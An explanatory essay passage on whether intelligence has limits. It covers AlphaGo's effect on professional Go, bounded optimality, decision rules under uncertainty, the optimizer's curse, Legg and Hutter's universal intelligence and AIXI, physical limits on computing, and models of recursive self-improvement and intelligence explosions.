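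Chess and Go are too large for anyone to have computed perfect play, so nobody knows how strong a perfect player would be. Stronger programs have shown that the best human players are well below that level. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. The next year, the company's AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, beat that version of AlphaGo 100–0.

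Human experts then improved too. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021, looking at the first 60 moves of each game. For each move, the program KataGo simulated 10,000 continuations, and the researchers compared the player's chance of winning after the move played with the chance after the move KataGo preferred. The quality of play changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after AlphaGo.

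Players might have memorised the programs' moves, so the researchers looked for improvement where memory would not help. The human moves that differed from KataGo's choice, about 60 per cent of the total, also improved. Moves made right after an opponent departed from the program's recommendations improved too, as did moves after the twentieth, by which point 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before. Players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier. Before AlphaGo, a game's first new move scored on average 0.61 points lower than other moves on the study's quality index, but afterwards the gap shrank to 0.09.

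The study has no comparison group of professionals who never saw the programs. KataGo may also rate a style like its own too highly, and it has blind spots. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a program built on KataGo, using a trick that another computer program had discovered. Still, the timing and size of the change are hard to explain without AI. Professionals improved once they saw better play, so the long plateau before 2016 was not a ceiling, though it would have been easy to mistake for one. Thousands of full-time experts had by then spent decades on a game with no hidden information and a clear result every time.

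### The best program for a given machine

A perfect route that takes 20 days to compute is useless if the storm arrives tomorrow. Russell and Subramanian's standard for attention, the best program for a given machine, applies to the whole decision. They call it *bounded optimality* and judge programs by their expected utility.

Suppose the shortest bus route through 40 villages takes ten hours to drive. A program that always sends the bus to the nearest remaining village finds a route immediately, but it is 25 per cent longer than the shortest. A second program keeps swapping stops to improve the route, and gets within 5 per cent of the shortest after five minutes and within 2 per cent after an hour.

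If the bus has to wait for its instructions, it delivers everyone after 12 hours 30 minutes with the nearest-village program, 11 hours 12 minutes with an hour of swapping, and 10 hours 35 minutes with five minutes of swapping. If these are the only programs available, five minutes of swapping is optimal for this machine, even though it nearly always produces an imperfect route. On a machine 12 times faster, the hour of swapping takes five minutes and the total falls to 10 hours 17 minutes. No computer could bring the total below ten hours, so unlimited computing power would save at most 35 minutes on this trip compared with the original machine.

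By this standard, a mistake does not prove that a reasoner could do better, because a rule of thumb that sometimes fails may be the best that a brain or a computer can manage in the time. To show that improvement is possible, someone has to find a better program for the same machine. That search can be extremely hard, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a looser standard. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it does at least as well as the best program would on the original machine, however complex the environment becomes.

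### When the choice rules disagree

Computing power does not help when the difficulty is deciding what to compute. The mayor has now heard about the old dam in the hills. One engineer puts its chance of failing at 10 per cent and another at 40 per cent, and neither has much evidence. She can leave the reservoir full, lower the water, or drain it and buy water elsewhere. The table shows the costs of each option, with the expected cost based on the first engineer's estimate of 10 per cent.

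| Option | Dam holds | Dam fails | Expected cost | Worst cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it full | 0 | 100 | **10** | 100 | 60 |
| Lower the water | 15 | 55 | 19 | 55 | **15** |
| Drain it | 40 | 40 | 40 | **40** | 40 |

Expected utility favours leaving the reservoir full, minimax regret favours lowering it, and maximin favours draining it. No option is dominated. The arithmetic is simple, so a superintelligence with the same evidence would get the same table. It might well find better evidence about the dam, but until it did, it would need some reason to prefer one rule over the others.

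Under maximin, the mayor would drain the reservoir even if the chance of failure were one in a billion. Under minimax regret, her choice can change when an option that nobody takes is added. Suppose a builder offers a new dam for 70, and the government promises to refund 65 if the old dam then fails. The new dam has a largest regret of 70, but it reduces the best possible cost of a failure from 40 to 5. The largest regret for lowering the water therefore rises to 50, while the largest regret for draining remains 40. Minimax regret now leads the mayor to drain the reservoir, though she has no intention of buying the new dam. Expected utility avoids both weaknesses but requires a probability. With the second engineer's estimate of 40 per cent, it also leads to lowering the water.

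Dominitz and Manski find minimax regret appealing because it limits how far a choice can fall short of the best one, whatever the true state of the world. But they don't think any single rule is best, and they quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote in 1967 that "situations in which a best decision rule exists are rare and uninteresting".

Many Bayesians disagree. Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951, in a review of Abraham Wald's work on maximin, but three years later he gave the best-known argument for expected utility. He proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if they had probabilities and maximised expected utility. If rationality requires these conditions, the other two rules are mistakes. But the theorem doesn't determine which probabilities to have, so both engineers can be consistent and still recommend different things.

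The physicist E. T. Jaynes went further and held that people with the same information should assign the same probabilities. The simplest way to do this is to assign equal probabilities to possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. If the possibilities are "holds" and "fails", the chance of failure is 50 per cent and the mayor should lower the water. If "fails" is split into "fails in heavy rain" and "fails in an earthquake", the chance of failure rises to two thirds and she should drain the reservoir. Jaynes had more careful rules, but people who share his aim still disagree about how to apply them.

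The philosopher Isaac Levi allowed a decision-maker to keep a range of probabilities and to take any option that is best for at least one of them. With a range from 10 to 40 per cent, the mayor may leave the reservoir full or lower it, but she must not drain it, because draining is best only above 62.5 per cent. On this view, reasoning can rule out bad options without identifying a single best one.

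### Values that resist ranking

Sometimes the decider knows exactly what each option will bring about and still can't say which is better. Suppose the town can afford to save either its medieval library or its nature reserve from the sea, and the mayor, after long thought, considers neither choice better. If the two were equally good, a small bonus, such as saving the library's garden as well, should settle the matter in the library's favour. So if the bonus doesn't settle it, the two were not equally good.

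Philosophers call this the *small-improvement argument* and disagree about what it proves. Joseph Raz concluded that some goods are incomparable, so reason permits either choice. Ruth Chang argues that the options are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. John Broome thinks that "better" is vague here, as "bald" is for a man with some hair. Donald Regan held that any two goods have a definite ranking, which the mayor may fail to see. Utilitarians who measure everything by welfare also expect a right answer in principle. A wiser adviser could find the ranking if Regan is right, but if Raz or Chang is right, neither option is better, though the mayor can still commit herself to one.

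Even if the mayor cannot rank all the plans, she can still make clear mistakes. Suppose she starts with a plan to save the library and its garden, switches to saving the reserve because that seems no worse, then switches to saving the library alone for the same reason. She has then lost the garden and gained nothing in return. She can avoid this by refusing any switch that leaves her with something worse than a plan she has already given up.

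Groups can have no best option even when every member has a clear ranking. Say three councillors vote on the dam. From best to worst, the first ranks the options as leave it full, lower it, drain it. The second's order is lower, drain, leave, and the third's is drain, leave, lower. Majorities then prefer leaving to lowering, lowering to draining, and draining to leaving. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no way of merging such rankings into one can meet a short list of mild-looking conditions. Economists who follow John Harsanyi think groups can avoid this problem by comparing how strongly each person is affected and adding up the results. That takes more information than the rankings contain, and not everyone agrees that such comparisons have a definite answer.

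### The optimizer's curse

Even when one option is best, the option that looks best turns out worse than expected on average. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006.

Suppose ten designs for a sea barrier would each save the town exactly 50. Engineers estimate each saving separately, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 10. Each estimate is right on average, but the mayor picks the highest, which is usually the one with the largest upward error.

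With only two designs, the effect is half the average gap between their errors, because the higher of two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them. If the errors are normal and each has standard deviation σ, the difference between them has standard deviation √2 × σ, and the average size of that difference is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation. The effect is therefore σ/√π, or about 0.56σ.

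For n designs, all the errors are below x standard deviations with probability Φ(x)^n, where Φ is again the share of a normal distribution below x. The rate at which this probability rises gives the distribution of the largest error. Its average is

overstatement = σ × ∫ x × n × φ(x) × Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

where φ is the bell curve and the integral covers all values of x.

| Number of equally good options | Average overstatement |
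|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ |

The winning design's estimated value is therefore about 65.4 on average, but its actual value is 50. A more powerful planner that examines 1,000 designs with the same accuracy will expect 82.4 on average and still get 50. As the number of designs increases, the overestimate grows ever more slowly but has no upper limit, so a planner that considers more designs should be more sceptical of the winner's estimated value.

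The remedy is to move each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand. Suppose designs really do differ, with true savings normally distributed around 50 with standard deviation τ. Then the best corrected estimate is

corrected estimate = 50 + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (estimate − 50)

If τ and σ are both 10, the correction halves each estimate's distance from 50. The highest of ten estimates averages 71.8, which the correction lowers to 60.9, the amount the chosen design saves on average. The correction works for the winner because it gives the expected saving given the evidence, and choosing by that same evidence adds no new information. If all the designs are equally good, τ is zero and every corrected estimate is 50, which is what each design actually saves.

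Shrinking equally reliable estimates doesn't change their order, but it may change whether the mayor builds anything. A barrier that costs 65 looks worth building when its estimated value is 71.8, but not after that estimate shrinks to 60.9. When some estimates are more reliable than others, shrinking can also change their order. An estimate of 80 with a typical error of 20 shrinks to 56, while an estimate of 70 with a typical error of 5 shrinks only to 66.

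Considering more designs still helps. With 100 designs instead of ten, the one estimated to save the most would actually save 67.7 on average instead of 60.9, although its uncorrected estimate would be further from the truth. More accurate estimates would also help. With no errors, the mayor would save an average of 65.4 when choosing from ten designs and 75.1 when choosing from 100.

To make this correction, the mayor has to know roughly how much designs vary and how large the errors are, perhaps from records of earlier projects. The correction can also mislead if the designs' savings don't follow a bell curve. Suppose 99 designs in 100 save 50 and the other is a breakthrough that saves 150. The average is 51 and the standard deviation is again about 10, so the formula would cut an estimate of 150 to about 100. But an ordinary design would need an error of ten standard deviations to look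 that good, so the estimate is almost certainly right. And if the engineers based every estimate on the same faulty model of the sea, their errors are not independent. Comparing the designs will not reveal the shared error, but checking the model against measured waves might.

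## Whether intelligence has a maximum

The lowest cost the mayor can reach limits performance on one task. Intelligence covers many tasks, so anyone who asks whether it has a maximum must first combine performance on all of them into a single measure. Whether there is a maximum, and how far away it is, depends on how they combine them.

### A score over all computable tasks

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter made the best-known attempt to define intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). After reviewing psychologists' definitions, they settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is whatever it acts on, such as a maze, a game or a town with storms. After each action the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible.

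For the "wide range", Legg and Hutter take every environment that a computer program could simulate. There are infinitely many, so they can't all count equally. Environments with shorter programs count more, and each extra bit of program halves the weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here Υ is the intelligence of agent π, K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for environment μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. The sum runs over all environments. An example with only three environments shows how it works.

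| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Chess specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a lit button | 1 bit | 1/2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Escaping from a maze | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Chess | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **0.2** | **0.575** |

Real programs are much longer. If the shortest program for chess has 1,000 bits, playing chess perfectly adds only about 10⁻³⁰¹ to an agent's score. Legg and Hutter accept that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, would score very low because it could only play chess.

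The score cannot exceed 1, because Legg and Hutter allow no environment to give a total reward above 1 and the weights add up to at most 1. Each environment's weight is the chance of producing its shortest program by tossing a coin for each bit, which is 2^(−n) for a program of n bits. The programs are written so that none is the beginning of another, so one series of tosses can produce only one of them, and the chances cannot add up to more than 1.

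Legg and Hutter chose to cap reward so that they would not have to say how much a reward today is worth compared with one next year. Without the cap, an environment with a weight of one in a thousand could give a reward of 1,000, one with a weight of one in a million could give a million, and so on. Each could add 1 to the score, so the score would have no maximum. The cap suits tasks that can be fully completed, such as curing a patient, better than open-ended tasks, such as adding to knowledge.

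### AIXI, the highest scorer

Hutter had already described an agent, AIXI, that gets the highest possible score. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as possible, with the weights above as probabilities. It discards environments that its observations contradict, works out what each action could lead to in the rest, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No agent can score higher, because the score is also an expected reward under the same weights.

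AIXI can still do worse than a less intelligent agent in a particular environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. A player who says yes gets the note, but the man shoots anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. After twelve notes, any sensible player would say yes again, while a less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. AIXI's policy is best on average, like the mayor's policy of evacuating before storms that mostly miss.

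Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can calculate K. To confirm that a 50-bit program is the shortest for some environment, a computer would have to check what every shorter program does. Some of them run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify which ones. A computer can keep running all the shorter programs and lower its estimate of K whenever it finds a new shortest one that works. The estimate will eventually be right, but the computer cannot confirm when it is. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) therefore calls AIXI a definition rather than an algorithm.

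*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that ordinary programs can nevertheless come as close to AIXI's score as anyone likes. The paper's version of the measure gives later rewards less weight. If each step counts 5 per cent less than the one before, everything after the hundredth step makes up less than 1 per cent of the total. A program that stores AIXI's moves for the first hundred steps in a table and then acts at random is therefore within 0.01 of the maximum. But nobody could compute the table's entries, and if the environment can return ten different observations at each step, the table needs about 10¹⁰⁰ of them, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

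By this measure, intelligence has a ceiling, but no program reaches it. For every program there is another that gets closer, so there is no smartest program. On a real computer, however, only finitely many programs fit in memory, so one of them must be the best. That program is the bounded optimum that Russell and Subramanian defined.

### Objections to the weights

The length of a program depends on the programming language, which theorists represent by a "reference machine". Switching languages changes the length of each shortest program by at most the length of a translator between the two languages. But a 100-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of about 10³⁰.

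Leike and Hutter show how much an agent's intelligence score can depend on the choice of reference machine. A reference machine could give 99.9 per cent of the weight to a world with a single choice, in which pressing the red button brings the maximum reward forever and pressing the blue button brings nothing. An agent that presses red will then score above 0.999 and one that presses blue below 0.001, whatever else they can do. An AIXI designed for a different reference machine might press blue. One reference machine can be chosen so that AIXI scores close to zero, and another so that an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum.

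Experience doesn't always correct bad weights. Suppose an agent starts out nearly certain that breaking some rule will end all future reward. It will follow the rule as long as doing so brings any reasonable reward, so it will never discover that the danger was imaginary. Forcing the agent to explore solves this problem, but makes it take risks it has good reason to avoid.

Most people would call such reference machines contrived, but nobody has managed to define a natural one. Leike and Hutter describe a 2010 attempt that defined natural machines as those that other machines can easily imitate. It failed because the calculation had no solution. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including Legg and Hutter, say that theorists often treat the choice of machine as irrelevant in the limit, but concede that it may matter in practice. Calling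 AIXI the most intelligent agent therefore means only that it is the most intelligent by a particular weighting.

Dominitz and Manski object to any weighting by simplicity. Legg and Hutter defend the preference for simplicity with the intelligence-test puzzle of which number follows 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone says 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the first four numbers equally well and gives 58. Dominitz and Manski reply that the arguments for simplicity in machine learning are practical. Simple models take less computing and tend to make better predictions on new data, but that does not show that the world is simple.

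But some bias against complexity is unavoidable. There are infinitely many programs but only finitely many below any given length, so if the probabilities add up to 1, the share left for very long programs must shrink towards zero. This doesn't mean each extra bit should halve the probability, or that the shorter of two particular hypotheses is more likely. Genewein and colleagues mention that one could instead measure performance on tasks that people care about, now or in future. That seems closer to what most people want to know, but strictly limiting the measure to such tasks would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI.

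### Software and the machine that runs it

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, attributes the trouble with reference machines to a deeper mistake, which he compares to Descartes's separation of mind from body. A program does nothing until hardware interprets it, and the same string of bits might play chess on one machine and crash another. Bennett argues that it makes no sense to call software intelligent in itself, because only the program, the machine and their surroundings together can succeed or fail at anything.

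Bennett proposes to treat the mind as part of its environment and to define intelligence as the ability to generalise from few examples. In his theory, the best learner chooses the "weakest" rule that fits the examples, meaning the one that rules out the least beyond what the examples require, rather than the shortest. A system that learns this way and has the best possible vocabulary for describing its task would reach the upper bound on intelligence. Bennett says no one can build such a system, because real systems have finite vocabularies, and concludes that advanced AI will be safer but more limited than others have supposed.

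The point about hardware is sound, and people who rate chess computers already test program and machine together. But the new upper bound also depends on a weighting. Bennett assumes that all tasks are equally likely, reasoning that the environment has no preferences among goals, whereas Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments. Bennett also does not estimate how far people or computers are from his bound, so the bound can't show that AI will be safe. A system could fall far short of it and still greatly outperform people.

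### How the choice of scale changes the picture

Even people who agree on which of two systems is more intelligent may disagree about how much more. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) illustrates this with chess, where players have Elo ratings. A 400-point lead means odds of winning of 10 to 1, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. The table shows four versions of a program playing against the same opponent, with draws counted as half a win.

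| Version | Lead in rating points | Odds of winning | Share of points won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 3 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 4 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

If the developers release one version a year, progress is linear in ratings and exponential in odds. The share of points won, however, has nearly stopped rising. All three descriptions are correct, just as the returns to a better storm alarm were constant on one scale and diminishing on another.

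A scale can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Engineers, for example, often measure the average time between failures. Suppose an AI system has the same chance of a serious mistake in every hour of work.

| Reliability over one hour | Average time between mistakes | Task length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 hours | 7 hours |
| 99% | 100 hours | 69 hours |
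| 99.9% | 1,000 hours | 693 hours |
| 100% | infinite | infinite |

The last column resembles the "time horizon" that the research organisation METR uses to track AI progress. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Ord points out that an infinite time horizon would mean only that a system never fails at the kinds of task in METR's test. It might still be poor at learning on the job or at inventing anything. Another system might also solve much harder problems, or do the same tasks with much less computation.

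Some conclusions hold on any scale that keeps systems in the same order, and others depend on which scale we pick.

| Conclusion | Does it survive a change of scale? |
|---|---|
| System A is better than system B | Yes |
| No possible system is better than A | Yes |
| A is twice as good as B | No |
| Progress is slowing down | No |
| The measure can rise without limit | Only if the new scale has no upper end either |

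The last row comes from Ord, who calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without limit unless the other does. Ratings and odds are similar, so if one goes to infinity by a certain date, the other does too. Odds and the share of points won are not similar, because the share cannot exceed 100 per cent.

Physicists had the same difficulty with black holes. The first mathematical description had infinities at the edge as well as at the centre, and physicists took decades to establish that the infinities at the edge came only from the choice of coordinates.

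This ambiguity affects decision quality less. The mayor's costs of 10 and 100 reflect how she would trade one risk against another, so squaring them or taking their logarithms would change which gambles she prefers. If her first million dollars of forecasting equipment lowers her expected cost by 5 and her second by 1, returns to her spending really do diminish. But this example covers only equipment in one town, so it doesn't show whether returns to intelligence diminish.

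### Physical limits on computation

The laws of physics limit what any computer can do, whatever scale we use for intelligence. Genewein and colleagues list limits on energy, speed, the density of information and the time signals take to travel.

- **Energy:** Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases heat of at least k × T × ln 2, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.
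- **Speed:** Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in 1998 that a system with energy E can pass through at most 4E/h distinct states per second, where h is Planck's constant. If all the mass of a one-kilogram computer were available as energy, this would allow about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ steps per second.
- **Density:** Jacob Bekenstein showed in 1981 that a region of a given size and energy can hold only so much information. For one kilogram in a ball 10 centimetres in radius, the limit is about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits.
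- **Signal delay:** Nothing travels faster than light, which takes 3.3 nanoseconds to cover a metre.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations per second and has about 6 × 10¹¹ bits of main memory, so it is more than 30 powers of ten below both the speed limit and the density limit. Later chips are better, but not by enough to close much of either gap. These limits have little practical meaning, though, because a computer running at the maximum speed would be a ball of plasma at hundreds of millions of degrees.

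The energy limit is closer. The H100 uses 700 watts, or about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. If we assume that each operation erases 5,000 bits, the chip uses about 50,000 times Landauer's minimum. Ord notes that even the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of the physical limits, so engineers might need a different technology to close most of this gap. In principle, a computer that never erased anything could use less energy than Landauer's minimum, but it would have to run slowly.

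How much a 50,000-fold gain would matter again depends on the returns to more computing. If each tenfold increase in computing brings the same improvement, a 50,000-fold gain brings fewer than five such improvements. Better algorithms and more electricity would add to that.

Signal delay limits how large a computer can be and still work as a unit. Light travels 15 centimetres in one cycle of a 2-gigahertz processor. It would need at least 42 milliseconds to cross a computer the size of the Earth, in which time each processor would complete 85 million cycles. The computer's parts would therefore have to work mostly on their own and exchange data only rarely.

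### Limits on brains

Brains face much tighter limits than computers. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres per second, so a signal takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a human brain. In that time, light in an optical fibre travels 300 kilometres.

Evolution could not easily have made brains faster or denser. According to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, doubling the width of a nerve fibre doubles its energy use but speeds up its signals by only about 40 per cent. Thinner fibres save energy and space but are less reliable, because the tiny valves that produce their signals sometimes open by accident. The brain's thinnest fibres probably already fire by accident about six times a second, and slightly thinner ones would misfire more than 100 times a second. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin concluded that many fibres in the brain are close to the physical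 limit, but he expected diminishing returns from bigger brains rather than a hard limit.

These limits apply to anything made of neurons. When the newest chips had 22-nanometre transistors, Scientific American warned that at about 10 nanometres a single stray atom could make a transistor unpredictable. Engineers avoided much of that problem by giving transistors a new shape that needs fewer added atoms. The article noted that engineers can redesign a chip from scratch, whereas evolution has to modify what already exists.

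Even if the human brain uses energy very efficiently, machines could still outcompete it. A reader of the forum post *brain efficiency much more than you wanted to know* compares this to flight, where planes easily beat birds if what matters is how quickly one can get from New York to London. The same discussion mentions an energy cost of $2,000 a year for each human-level AI agent, which would be many times the cost of feeding a brain but much less than most salaries.

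### Whether AI could level off near human ability

Alongside the physical limits, Genewein and colleagues list five other kinds that would bind a superintelligence.

- Some experiments take as long as they take, because nobody can simulate a living body or an economy precisely enough to replace them.
- Building things takes time, energy and materials, and some arrangements of matter are impossible.
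- Measurements are imprecise and knowledge is incomplete, which restricts both prediction and control.
- Some problems need too much computing, although good approximate answers are often much cheaper.
- Logic leaves some questions without any general method of solution, such as whether a given program will ever stop.

They add that we can rarely determine from these limits whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as stop people from ageing. The limits rule out omniscience and omnipotence, but not large advantages over people.

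Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if we count groups of AI systems working together. Engineers can speed up a digital system, enlarge its memory and copy it along with everything it has learned. Copies can also share what they learn much faster than people can talk. None of these advantages depends on a single system reasoning better than the best human.

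This argument is strong on speed and numbers, since no law of physics limits intelligence to the speed of nerve fibres or the size of a skull. But more copies help only with some tasks. Ten thousand copies that all see the same blood-test score will still misdiagnose 31 per cent of the patients in the two-infection clinic. A plateau near human level is therefore quite possible on a task where people already use the evidence almost perfectly, but unlikely across all tasks at once.

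A more general argument for a plateau is that many tasks have a best possible result, so performance must level off as systems approach that limit (an *asymptote*). This is true of any score with an upper limit, but it doesn't show that the limit is near human performance, or that systems close to it are nearly equal in ability. Suppose one chess program wins 99.9 per cent of the points against the human champion and its successor wins 99.99 per cent. A graph of results against the champion would show almost no progress, but by the Elo formula the successor would take about 91 per cent of the points in a match between the two programs.

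AI could also stall well below the limits of intelligence. Ord lists several ways this might happen. The best neural network may be much worse than the best possible algorithm, and training data may lack information that nobody has put into words. Resources could also run out, since the solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars. Getting past these limits would take a new kind of algorithm, new data or more resources, so a plateau in one generation of AI systems would be weak evidence about the maximum level of intelligence.

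## Whether self-improvement can continue without limit

If AI systems stop improving because they need a new kind of algorithm, another AI system might invent it. In *recursive self-improvement*, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. I. J. Good, who later proved the theorem about free information, argued in 1965 that this process would make AI improve faster and faster.

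### Good's argument

Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. The passage that Ord quotes contains this argument:

1. Suppose that someone builds an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design still better ones, and so on. (Good leaves this step unstated.)
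5. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi doubts that machines will soon be able to build anything smarter than people. She argues that nobody can specify what the machines would have to do, because anyone who knew would have done it already, so there is no rational basis for concern. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that this reasoning would dismiss every technology not yet invented. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine", and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. Häggström's reply is a good answer to a blanket dismissal. AI researchers also seldom know beforehand which design will work. They try many changes and keep the ones that help,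 and a machine could do the same.

The last step doesn't follow from the others. Suppose the best human designer scores 100 on some scale and the first ultraintelligent machine scores 200. Each machine designs a better one, but each gain is half the previous one. The next machines score 250, 275 and 287.5, and none ever reaches 300. People are far behind, but only because step 1 assumed it, and there is no intelligence explosion. Whether one happens depends on how fast the gains shrink or grow.

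### A model of growth

Economists' models of the loop, as Ord explains, usually make the rate of improvement proportional to capability, A, raised to some power r:

dA/dt = k × A^r

Here dA/dt is the rate at which A grows, and k is a constant. The exponent r determines how the doubling time changes as A grows. Each doubling adds twice as much to A as the one before, but A is growing 2^r times as fast, so the doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long.

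If r is below 1, capability keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When r is 0, for example, capability rises by the same amount every year. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential.

If r is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last by a fixed fraction, so infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. If r is 2 and the first doubling takes a year, the next ones take six months, three months and so on, and A becomes infinite after two years. Mathematicians call that point a *singularity*. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. The claim is that such a curve might fit well for a while, perhaps over a very large range of capabilities, before something stops the growth.

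### Where r comes from

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of how research produces new technology. To apply it to AI, let A measure how efficiently AI systems use their computing power, and assume that they already do research as well as people and that the number of chips stays fixed. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, which affects the next doubling in two ways.

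Twice as many researchers work faster, but usually less than twice as fast, because some of them duplicate one another's work. They multiply progress by 2^λ, where λ (lambda) is at most 1. Meanwhile, they have already made the easiest discoveries, so the same effort now produces percentage gains 2^β times more slowly, where β (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Since the general model gives 2^(1−r) for the same ratio,

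r = 1 + λ − β

The loop speeds up if adding researchers speeds progress more than the harder problems slow it. Suppose λ is 0.6, so that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 52 per cent faster, and that the first doubling takes a year.

| β | r | Next doubling, compared with the last | First ten doublings | Following ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 13% shorter | 5.8 years | 1.4 years |
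| 0.6 | 1 | Same length | 10 years | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 15% longer | 20 years | 81 years |

Ten doublings make a system about a thousand times as efficient. A modest difference in β determines whether efficiency becomes infinite after 7.7 years, as in the top row, or stays finite, as in the bottom row, where the second thousandfold gain takes most of a lifetime.

If the number of human researchers stayed fixed as technology improved, r would be 1 − β, which is below 1. Technology still grows exponentially in Jones's model because the population also grows. AI researchers could multiply much faster than people.

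Ord points out that this model describes a *labour* explosion, because A measures how cheaply AI systems run, not how intelligent they are. He regards it as a rough lower bound, since the systems could also work on making themselves smarter.

### Faster than exponential, but finite

In the power-law model, all growth faster than an exponential leads to a singularity. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the model. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of A because colleagues' work helps a little. The rate of improvement is then proportional to A × log A, and the logarithm of A grows exponentially. A might go from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million in successive years. A eventually outgrows any exponential, but it is finite at every date, so there is no singularity.

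This type of growth looks like a rare exception only if one ignores the time each round of improvement takes, which Ord calls the *generation time*. Equations like Jones's treat improvement as continuous, but developers have to design, train and test a new AI system before it can help with the next. If every round takes at least a month, there can be at most 120 rounds in ten years. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total is finite too, however large the gains become.

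Infinitely many rounds of self-improvement can finish by a fixed date only if the length of each round shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Suppose the first round takes 12 months. If each round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into 24 months. If the nth round instead takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and so on), the rounds also shrink towards zero, but too slowly. Ten rounds take about three years and a thousand take about seven and a half, and the total keeps growing without limit as more rounds are added.

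Ord proves that a singularity occurs if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. If the generations shorten quickly enough, the same gain in each generation is sufficient. Otherwise, no gain per generation, however large, produces a singularity.

He thinks generation times are very unlikely to fall arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips may take decades, and designing a better training process takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but the gains from doing only that would probably run out soon.

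Growth without a singularity could still be extremely fast. If capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the third and so on, it would never become infinite, but by Ord's formula for this pattern it would be about 1,300 times higher after a year. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

### Where the process might stop

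In the power-law model, growth never stops completely, whatever the value of r. Ord calls this a by-product of the model's simplicity. Real self-improvement could level off at any of the ceilings already mentioned, such as gaps in the training data, the limits of neural networks or silicon chips, and the resources of a single solar system. Ord adds that weaknesses in the first AI system could stall the process before it reaches any of those ceilings.

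An intelligence explosion might stop well below the limits of intelligence itself, and explosions that start from different systems might stop at different levels. Writers who describe the result as omniscient or perfectly rational tacitly assume that it reaches those limits. Even an optimal reasoner could lose a game set up to its disadvantage.

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could plausibly go through several phases. While people do all the research, capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls towards machine speed and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time can't fall further, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much faster rate than before. Finally, the system approaches a ceiling and growth slows, making the whole curve S-shaped.

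### Diminishing returns

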